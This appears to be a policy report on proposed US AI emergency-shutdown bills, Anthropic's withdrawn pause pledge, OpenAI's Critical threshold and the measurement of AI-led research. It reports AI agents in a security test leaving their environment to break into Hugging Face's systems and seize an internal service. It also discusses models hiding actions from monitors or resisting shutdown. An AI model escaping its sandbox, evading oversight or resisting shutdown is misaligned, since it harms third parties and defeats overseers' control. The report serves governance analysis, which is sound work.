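| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting a new Under Secretary for AI Security |
| Trigger | An incident that has already happened | A present or impending catastrophic risk |
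| Models covered | Those that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop | Those that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train |
| Companies covered | Those that sell such technology and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year | Any that has trained, or started to train, such a model |
| Training | Not mentioned | Covered |
| Internal use | Unclear | Covered |
| Duration | No limit | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final order, renewable |
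| Appeal | To the Secretary within 48 hours; to a federal appeals court within 60 days | A hearing at the Commerce Department; a federal court only after a final order |
| Highest penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million a day per violation; up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations |
| Working means of shutdown | Required | Not explicitly required |

The two bills set similar thresholds for models. If a rented chip performs 400 trillion calculations a second in practice and costs $3 an hour, $100 million buys about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, half the FRONTIER Act's figure. As computing gets cheaper, the same sum will buy more, so the Kill Switch Act would gradually stop covering smaller models unless Homeland Security changed the definition in its yearly update.

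Homeland Security could act only after a "covered incident", which means one of four events outside structured testing:

1. The model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. The model does something that its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. The model hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
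4. The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the rule about deaths and damage requires harm to have occurred. Read literally, the rule about hiding would apply to a customer-service agent that kept a failed refund out of its log. The order must be proportionate to the incident, so the Secretary probably could not shut down a whole model over a refund, but such broad rules leave much to the Secretary's judgement.

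The Commerce Secretary could act before an incident occurs but would need to foresee a much larger one, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Lawful activity of the federal government does not count.

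The difference would matter in a case like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, whose developers had inconclusive signs that it was deceiving them. Under the Kill Switch Act, the government would have to determine that the model had hidden something, but would not have to predict a disaster. The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination", but only if the danger were catastrophic and close. Inconclusive evidence would more easily support the provisional order, which could also stop the model's internal use.

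The Kill Switch Act might not cover Agent-4, depending on what "such technology" means in its definition of a covered company. To be covered, a company must operate the technology, offer "such technology" to others and earn its revenue from "such technology". If the phrase refers to large models in general, a company that sells one large model is covered for all of them, including those that only its staff use. If it refers to the particular model, an unreleased model falls outside the bill. It is also unclear whether the bill covers training. The Secretary may order any proportionate action, which might include stopping a training run, but the actions listed in the bill all concern running a model, giving people access to it or shutting it down.

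#### How an order would end

The FRONTIER Act has the more careful procedure. An order must include the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the company meets them or the danger passes. A provisional order followed by one final order could last about 135 days, after which the Secretary would need to make a new written finding every 90 days. But apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one followed. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company could apparently go to court at once, but the order would have no end date and no conditions for lifting it. The Fable 5 order also had no conditions for lifting it.

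The criminal penalty may weigh more heavily on executives than the fines do, because those who decided to keep a model running could face prison. At the highest fine, a company that just meets the Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold would owe a year's sales from its models after 25 days, but the largest developers could pay for much longer.

#### Keeping the means to comply

Only the Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running and to end users' access to it. A company could receive a FRONTIER Act order and have no quick way to obey it. After a Kill Switch Act order, a company would have to preserve the model's weights, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, and officials would then check.

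The FRONTIER Act is more thorough about which copies must stop. Its shutdown orders cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, unless the order provides otherwise. A duty to stop a whole model family would work much better alongside a duty to track its members, as OpenAI's search in July showed. Neither bill would let officials recall published weights from people who had already downloaded them.

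If Congress passed both bills as written, they would partly conflict. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorise such a restriction only if it referred to section 8 by name, and the Kill Switch Act does not. A small amendment could add the reference.

### The Hugging Face breach

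In July, AI agents taking a security test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's live systems. Suppose both bills had been law by then, with their rules in place, and the unreleased model behind most of the activity had been large enough for both to cover.

Under the Kill Switch Act, OpenAI could have argued that no covered incident had occurred, because the agents were taking a structured test throughout. The counterargument would be that the test legally ended when the agents left the test environment. The bill describes red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, as happening "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the dispute could have taken time to settle.

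OpenAI could also have argued that the agents pursued the goal it had given them, a good score, by means it had not intended. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, gave much the same account to the libertarian magazine Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), saying that the system did what its operators directed and found weaknesses in software along the way. But the bill lists acting against instructions in a high-stakes setting as an example of an unintended goal, so the argument would probably fail if OpenAI had told the agents to stay inside the test. The argument would be stronger if the instructions had left the limits unclear.

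Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would apply to the model more easily because it covers internal use and has no exception for testing. The breach also fits the category of a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. However, the Commerce Secretary would have had to conclude that the model threatened an impending incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Amodei's warning of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage concerned a more capable swarm 6 to 12 months later. Lawyers could argue for years about whether such damage is impending, although a provisional order would need only a preliminary judgement.

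Timing limits both bills more than their definitions do. OpenAI did not link the attack to its own agents until a week after it ended, so an order at that point could not have prevented the break-in. The order could have forced OpenAI to preserve evidence and stop the model everywhere. Under the Kill Switch Act, officials would also have checked the result and might have found the last checkpoint before 29 July.

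Reporting deadlines might have made an earlier order possible. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control of a model. If the takeover counted, a report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face's live systems. The Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days, so a report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. But OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, which suggests that its staff did not think they had lost control. The FRONTIER Act does not define loss of control, so a developer could easily take the same view of a similar incident.

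### Two years of handovers without an incident

Suppose an insurance company buys access to a large model and lets AI agents settle small claims. A few months later the agents set prices, and then they choose which customers to refuse and which staff to hire. After two years they make most of the company's decisions. The agents follow their instructions, nobody is hurt and profits rise.

Neither bill allows an emergency order against this company, because it does not develop models or sell access to them and so is neither a covered company nor a frontier developer. The government could in principle order the model's developer to stop supplying insurers, since section 8 allows restrictions on particular users and purposes. But the FRONTIER Act counts only harm from a single incident, and the Kill Switch Act requires an incident to have happened. A loss of control through many harmless handovers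 meets neither condition, however much control is lost.

The Kill Switch Act's $100 million damage test might cover a slow harm, because it does not require the damage to happen all at once. If the agents wrongly refused 200,000 claims worth $500 each, in a way that neither the insurer nor the developer intended, the total would reach $100 million, and officials could then order the developer to act. Officials could do nothing about the insurer's reliance on the agents while the agents worked as intended.

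The clause on backups comes closest to addressing the insurer's problem. When writing the shutdown rules, Homeland Security must consider requiring companies to be able to move operations that depend on a model to a backup system or an earlier version. It must also consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. A strong rule on backups would keep a shutdown tolerable as dependence grew. But the Secretary could decide against such a rule, the duty would fall on the company selling the model, and an earlier version of the model would not restore the judgement of staff the insurer no longer employs.

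The FRONTIER Act would help more when the company delegating work to AI is itself a frontier developer. A developer that let its models run more and more of its research and security would have to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The largest developers would also need a licensed outside verifier to assess their safety practices at least every six months, and officials would receive these assessments. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary for a possible emergency order.

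These reports could show delegation growing, but the bill does not require anyone to measure it or to act when it reaches a particular level. The verifier must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard also makes gradual delegation easy to approve, because the benefit of each handover is easier to see than the risk.

### Who should hold the switch

Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who wrote the Kill Switch Act with Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, wants the government to be able to overrule a developer. In a statement from his office, he argued that dangerous systems might resist human intervention and that the federal government needs "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". Company staff would carry out the shutdown but could not refuse to do so.

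The AI Emergency Button Act from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to install a kill switch, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The company, not the government, would be responsible for using it. This suits a company that recognises a danger and wants to act. It does little when staff misjudge the danger, as OpenAI's on-call team did on 27 June when it let the suspicious test continue, or when the company fears losing ground to a competitor.

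Thierer opposes any government mandate. He thinks officials are very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion, and more likely to misuse it. He also expects companies to treat the legal minimum as enough and stop competing on safety. The Fable 5 order supports his worry about misuse, but it also shows that officials will use whatever power they have, even if Congress meant the law for something else. Section 8 would require them to give reasons and would impose time limits, which might restrain them better than relying on export rules.

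The draft text of the Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Reason called the bill a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident, but the sponsors had written it before the incident became public. The incident probably did help bring the bill attention.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published by the legal outlet Lawfare, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) raise the more basic problem that it remains unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The House bills settle who would decide. Section 8 is clear about what would be shut off, but the Kill Switch Act is not, at least for training and internal use. Both bills are weakest on when a shutdown is justified, because the decision in an emergency would depend on phrases such as "impending" and "structured testing".

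Colgan and colleagues add that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. This criticism applies only partly to the Kill Switch Act, which requires a working shutdown capability and provides for compliance checks. The Act would not help with a system running on hardware that nobody had located.

Foreign customers also have reason to care who can order a shutdown. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, a British legal commentary, complained that the Fable order had cut off the United Kingdom without warning. Under the Kill Switch Act, developers would have to notify users of an order, but neither House bill would give foreign governments a say.

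US states may also want a kill switch. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom told a panel of experts to consider one, nearly two years after he vetoed a state bill that would have required it, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The list does not include shutdown equipment, so a California requirement might survive, though developers would surely contest it.

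### Whether a switch is enough

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has endorsed kill switches. Bill Gates, the company's co-founder, calls them insufficient without continuous monitoring. The two positions are compatible, since kill switches and monitoring can be used together, but they imply different priorities for funding and legislation.

The Hugging Face breach supports Gates, since OpenAI had a working switch but used it only after the attack was over. Monitoring alone would not have been enough either, since the alert of 27 June was dismissed.

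His point is even stronger for the insurer. Its managers can already shut off the AI by cancelling the contract at any time, but they lack a reason to do so on any particular day. Only a record of how many decisions the agents make, and how many the staff could take back, would give them one, and someone would still have to act on it.

The Kill Switch Act is closer to Nadella's view, although its broad triggers would be of little use without monitors to detect hidden actions. The FRONTIER Act is partly in line with Gates's view because it includes regular summaries and assessments. But a report every three months is far from continuous monitoring and could come too late to stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted about two days.

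### The bills in December 2026

None of the three bills appears to have passed either chamber of Congress by December 2026. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's online record, *US HB9925* (2026), listed no further action by early September. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it. The Kill Switch Act also has support from both parties, but The Indian Express described it as stalled in September.

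On 16 September, Kennedy tried to speed up his bill by asking the Senate for unanimous consent, which skips the usual steps but fails if one senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI instead. Kennedy refused, arguing that another study would cause more delay. Paul's objection blocked the faster procedure but did not defeat the bill. The day before, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported that the Senate had no timetable for a vote on it.

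Paul's objection has some force against a mandate with vague terms. The House bills are less open to it because their computing thresholds exclude most medical software, though not software built on a frontier model. Public worry has not been enough to advance any of the bills. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

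## Anthropic's pledge to pause, made in 2023 and withdrawn in 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic voluntarily promised to stop making its models more capable whenever its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026 without ever having announced a pause under it.

### How a precommitted threshold works

A precommitted threshold needs a measured level, an action that must follow, a named person or body that decides whether the level has been reached, and a penalty for ignoring it. For example, a hospital might decide that once software decides 40 percent of its emergency admissions without a doctor's involvement, it will add no more software until staff have run the department unaided for a week. The medical director checks the figure every month, and the hospital loses part of its insurance cover if she ignores the threshold.

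This suits gradual loss of control, in which each small handover looks harmless by itself. Nobody could show that 40 percent is safe and 41 percent is dangerous, but a roughly correct limit that people keep is more useful than a better one they renegotiate every month.

A self-imposed limit is weak because whoever sets it can usually change it. A company keeps such a promise only while breaking it would hurt more than keeping it, and keeping it tends to hurt more as the company grows. A month's pause becomes more expensive as revenue rises and competitors catch up, while the embarrassment of a broken promise stays about the same.

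### The 2023 pledge

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow when handling dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it completed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Each higher level required stricter security and release conditions. If Anthropic could not meet them in time, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies.

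Anthropic planned to test its models whenever their effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is the computing power that training would have taken without any improvement in methods. The tests were meant to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 60 units, the tests would trigger at 10, and a model that just missed the trigger at 9 units would be tested again by 36.

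After a trigger, Anthropic would pause training unless the next level's safeguards were already in place. If the tests were too cautious, it would write better ones. If the danger was close, training would stay paused until the safeguards were ready. If a model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, would report to the board every quarter. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. It named no outside judge and no penalty for breaking the pledge, and it reserved the right to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe.

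The policy covered only direct damage on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. In a footnote, Anthropic excluded broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect part, although it called them important. Anthropic was therefore using its pledge, a tool suited to gradual loss of control, mainly against sudden catastrophes, and it measured what a model could do rather than how much people had come to rely on it.

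### Revisions before the withdrawal

Anthropic began loosening the policy after a year. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold margin because the science of testing was not precise enough to support that figure, and it doubled the longest interval between tests to six months. It also admitted that under the first version it had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed in one domain to design the tests to give the promised margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and nobody outside the company had a formal role in checking that judgement.

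The second version also widened the emergency exception. Under a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to admit the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

The policy changed the company's behaviour at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that its newest models would give little help to someone building a biological weapon. Its rules treated a model as above a threshold unless it could be shown to be below it, so Anthropic switched on the level 3 safeguards, including new filters that block dangerous requests and answers. In the same month it narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a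 model. Anthropic called the revision minor and said that the risks at level 3 did not justify the broader protection. Even so, the policy did not bind Anthropic very tightly, because the company could change a requirement just as it fell due.

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to another threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that did not contain that threshold.

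### What version 3.0 changed

Until 2026, Anthropic had described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter safeguards are now recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept the level 3 protections it already had.

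| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured level | Set tests with an early trigger | Broad descriptions of dangerous abilities, which Anthropic assesses case by case |
| Required action | Pause training or delay release until safeguards are ready | Publish a report on risks every three to six months; delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
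| Who decides | Company staff and executives; the board approves changes to the policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the case for going ahead rests heavily on competitors' risks |
| Cost of falling short | Embarrassment | Embarrassment, with more published evidence to cause it |

Anthropic consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, on changes to the policy. The risk reports must cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify going ahead. A separate roadmap lists safety goals that Anthropic does not treat as binding, though it publicly grades its progress toward them.

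Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress into one. The previous version estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so two years of progress in one would mean roughly 1,000-fold growth (35 × 35). Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it keeps a significant lead. It will also delay to match its competitors' safeguards if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the model is safe.

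Anthropic's policy would not require a delay in a close race in which at least one company is careless, because neither condition applies. This is the kind of race that worries Anthropic most. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. It paused some training that summer after its models had broken into outside systems, though no threshold required it to.

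### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic withdrew the pledge mainly because of competition. If one developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The two-company example has the same problem, since a company that slows alone does worse than one that races. Anthropic's policy influenced others at first, though a company gives up far less by writing a framework than by stopping a training run. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks, and governments drew on them for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

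In explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) also described a "zone of ambiguity" between showing that a model is safe and showing that it is dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing the tests didn't prove that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. By the time such a trial finishes, stronger models are available. Anthropic had hoped to use a crossed threshold to persuade governments and competitors to act, but it could not do that with an ambiguous result.

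Anthropic's other reasons concerned what a single company can achieve. The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The safeguards that the policy's higher levels might need could be beyond any one company, and RAND had judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that it would easily meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

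Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger a very expensive response. The same problem arises whenever a company judges whether it has crossed its own threshold. Version 3.0 reduces this incentive by making the consequences milder, but having outsiders assess the test results would also have reduced it while keeping the consequences in place.

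### The critics' reply

Many critics accepted that the old policy was unworkable but objected to how Anthropic had presented it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that withdrawing the promise openly was better than breaking it quietly later, but that people had relied on it and Anthropic had benefited from their trust. He cites Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When someone complained in an earlier online debate that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the conditions were "very clear".

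Anthropic could reply that the policy always allowed revisions and that the footnote on competitors was public. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argues that nobody knows enough about the future of AI to choose binding commitments wisely. This is a serious objection to detailed rules about distant dangers, but a less convincing reason to drop the pause itself, since a company can revise its tests and still promise to stop when it fails them. Mowshowitz also noticed that the old exception applied when a competitor crossed a threshold first, whereas Anthropic is now willing to cross one first.

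Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred honesty about that to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They value the risk reports, especially for models used only inside the company. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and version 3.0 requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Anthropic partly addressed this concern in April, when it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

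### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI faced a similar test in 2026 under its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. For hacking, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Under the April 2025 version, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified the safeguards for Critical models. Much like Anthropic's footnote, the framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

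In August, OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra on early evidence, before it was certain. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at the Critical level for hacking. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, but reserved the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

The threshold therefore had an effect, probably a larger one than Anthropic's pledge ever had on training. Because of it, OpenAI slowed down on a suspicion and spent the time on safeguards. But OpenAI itself measured the model, wrote the standard for adequate safeguards and judged that it had met that standard. The framework had always allowed the release of a Critical model with sufficient safeguards, and it did not keep one off the market for long.

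OpenAI later proposed that safety cases should come before large training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. The proposal would reverse the burden of proof, because ambiguous results would favour waiting, whereas under a threshold training continues until a test shows danger.

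Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a case written before training would have to rely on forecasts of the model's abilities, or on evidence that the company could contain a model much more capable than expected. Evidence about containment is easier to check, because outsiders can try to break out of the training environment before the run begins. The proposal also does not specify who would have the power to reject a case.

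### Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment

Anthropic had difficulty telling when a model had crossed a line, a kind of problem that economists have studied in the laboratory. In 2012 Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg reported an experiment designed with climate negotiations in mind. Students played in groups of ten for real money. Each could give up to 20 poker chips to a common pool, at a cost to themselves, and if the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. The players could make proposals and pledges beforehand, but these were not binding.

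Groups that knew the threshold was 150 chips mostly reached it. When groups knew only that it lay somewhere between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely, cooperation collapsed and they fell far short.

A simplified version with round numbers shows why. Suppose that each chip costs its owner 50 cents. If the threshold is 150 chips and each of the ten players gives 15, a player who holds one back saves 50 cents but loses €15, so nobody does. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, holding back one chip raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That costs the player 15 cents on average and saves 50, so each player holds back. But the chip is worth €1.50 to the group, and if everyone gave all their chips, each would pay €10 and be certain to avoid the €15 loss.

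Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies these findings to AI companies and writes that uncertainty about the consequences of crossing a threshold also destroys cooperation. But Barrett and Dannenberg found that players still cooperated when they knew the threshold but not how much they would lose by missing it. Experts' disagreement about how bad an AI catastrophe would be may therefore matter less than the fact that nobody can say where the danger begins.

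Reducing the uncertainty can help people cooperate, even if some remains. In the simplified game, if the players knew the threshold to within 20 chips, the last chip would be worth 75 cents to the person who gave it, and giving would pay again. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found a similar dividing line. Groups often avoided disaster when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide. Better tests of AI models might therefore help companies cooperate even if the tests never became exact.

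#### How far it carries over to AI companies

The AI companies' situation is harder than the game in two respects. The students all accepted that a threshold existed and that missing it would hurt everyone equally, whereas AI executives agree on neither point, and a company may expect to gain by reaching powerful AI first. The students' chips also added up, so a generous player could make up for a stingy one, but one reckless AI company might cause a catastrophe however careful the others were.

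Other differences make restraint easier for the companies than for the students in the experiment. Only a handful of companies are at the frontier, and they deal with one another for years and can watch and respond to what the others do. A student playing once for a few euros has less reason to build trust. Governments can also change the rules, which nobody in the laboratory could do. The experiment is good evidence for why vague danger discourages restraint, but it cannot predict how five or six companies will behave.

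It also suggests a remedy. Companies could agree on a limit without knowing where the real danger begins. They could set it well below the region that worries them, as an amount of computing power or a score on a fixed test, and attach a penalty to crossing it. In the simplified game with the wide range, a fine of 40 cents for every chip withheld would make giving worthwhile, because withholding one would then cost 55 cents and save 50.

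### What makes a threshold hold

Rules that bind competitors matter most, because competition was Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing. A pledge by one company gets harder to keep the longer the others ignore it. The FRONTIER Act could outlast a voluntary policy partly because it would apply to every large developer, though its emergency orders depend on an official's judgement of the danger rather than a fixed threshold.

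Outside verification has a more immediate use. Anthropic still promises that if it has strong evidence of its competitors' safeguards, it will match them and delay a highly capable model until it does. Competitors' own announcements are hardly strong evidence. Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026, could provide that evidence if they worked at every frontier company and could publish what they found. They would also take over assessments from the company that bears the consequences of the results.

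Voluntary policies include almost no penalties. Mengesha suggests that companies use a public registry to file plans for what they will do when a given trigger occurs, and post bonds that they forfeit if they fail to act. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework includes anything like this. But companies with money at stake would press for vague triggers or dispute whether one had occurred. Bonds are therefore easier to enforce when the trigger is a crude measure, such as computing power, than when it is a judgement about risk, even though the judgement is closer to what people fear.

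## Measuring how much work is handed to AI: Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's pledge to pause depended on tests of what its models could do, and few organisations measure how much work people actually hand over to AI. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026), a RAND paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, found no systematic reporting by frontier companies on how much of their research is done by AI systems.

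On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published the first figures from its R&D Automation Index, a prototype that estimates how much of the company's research and development Claude performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also gives figures on how the company oversees its AI agents and divides its computing power. Delegating AI research matters more than delegating most other kinds of work, because the models that do the research help to build the next ones.

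### How the index is built

Anthropic first listed the work its staff do by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026, including messages and documents, and sorting them into a hierarchy of 542 nodes. Of these, 378 are the most detailed categories, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then analyzed how people carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned a level of automation.

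The levels come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* describes its list of more than sixty AI research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. Epoch modelled the list on O*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks and skills, which economists use to follow automation across the economy.

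At level 0, people work without AI. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads" by completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system would find a problem, decide what work it required, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without human involvement.

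Suppose a program that prepares training data runs too slowly. At level 3, an engineer works out the cause and has Claude write each part of the repair. At level 4, she asks Claude to make the program twice as fast, and it finds the cause, rewrites the code and tests it before she looks at the result. At level 5, Claude would notice the problem and install the repair itself. So when Claude "leads" a task at level 4, a person still chooses the task and can reject the result.

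Claude led (level 4) less than 1 percent of the measured work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reported that more than 90 percent of the August work was at level 3 or above, so roughly two-thirds was at level 3. None was at level 5, full autonomy. Anthropic said it would keep publishing the figures, but EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still gave the August value on 17 October, and no newer one seems to have appeared by December.

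### How often someone should look

The two published values allow an illustrative calculation of how often a company would need to check such a measure. The calculation assumes that the share was exactly 1 percent in mid-February and 26 percent in mid-August, and that it grew logistically. Logistic growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off as the share approaches 100 percent. The odds, which are the share that AI leads divided by the share that it doesn't, grow at a constant percentage rate.

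The odds rose from 1/99 in February to 26/74 in August, about a 35-fold increase in 26 weeks, so they doubled about every five weeks. On this curve, the share passed 10 percent around 17 June and would have passed 50 percent around 7 October. The table shows when a company that began its reviews in mid-February would have noticed.

| Time between reviews | Shares the reviewers would see, up to February 2027 | Delay in noticing 10 percent | Delay in noticing 50 percent |
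|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1, 92 | 8 months | 4 months |
| Six months | 1, 26, 92 | 2 months | 4 months |
| Three months | 1, 6, 26, 67, 92 | 2 months | 5 to 6 weeks |
| One month | 1, 2, 3, 6, 10, 16, 26, 39, 53, 67 and so on | 4 weeks | 1 week |

Reviewers who met once a year would see 1 percent at one meeting and 92 percent at the next, so they would miss both crossings as they happened.

How often a company should check also depends on how long it takes to respond. If the warning level is 10 percent and the limit is 50 percent, the curve takes 16 weeks to rise from one to the other. A company that needs ten weeks to hire and train more reviewers must check at least every six weeks. One that can respond in a week could wait 15 weeks between checks, but it would have no margin for a faster rise.

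Two readings cannot establish the shape of the curve, however. If the February share was really 0.5 percent, the odds doubled about every four weeks. A straight line through 1 and 26 percent fits equally well and reaches 50 percent only in February 2027. The share probably rose in steps, because Claude's abilities improve when staff get a new model. The levels can exaggerate these steps, since two-thirds of the work is at level 3 and a modest improvement could move many tasks to level 4 at once.

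The logistic curve would put the index at about 53 percent in mid-October. The nearest published comparison, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The odds of success doubled about every 20 weeks on the shorter tasks and every 16 weeks on the longer ones, so each doubling took three to four times as long as in the Anthropic example. The two companies measure different things, so this doesn't refute the curve, but it is a reason not to assume that Claude led half of the work by October.

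### Testing the measure

Claude supplied both the evidence about how people work and the ratings. Using a separate model as judge prevents some errors, but two similar models are likely to share blind spots. A constant bias would distort the level of the index more than its trend, but a newer Claude might draw the line between collaborating and leading in a different place, which would distort the trend too. The task list also dates from July 2026, so the February figure presumably relies on a later reconstruction of how people worked that month.

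Outside evaluators could check the ratings with fairly little effort. If they rated 100 randomly chosen categories and counted each equally, their estimate would usually fall within about 9 percentage points of the result for the whole list. That would be precise enough to show whether the reported 26 percent should have been 10 percent, but not whether it should have been 20 percent. The result also depends on how the categories are weighted. If all 378 detailed categories counted equally, 26 percent would be about 98 of them, and a one-person, ten-minute chore would count as much as a project that occupied a whole team.

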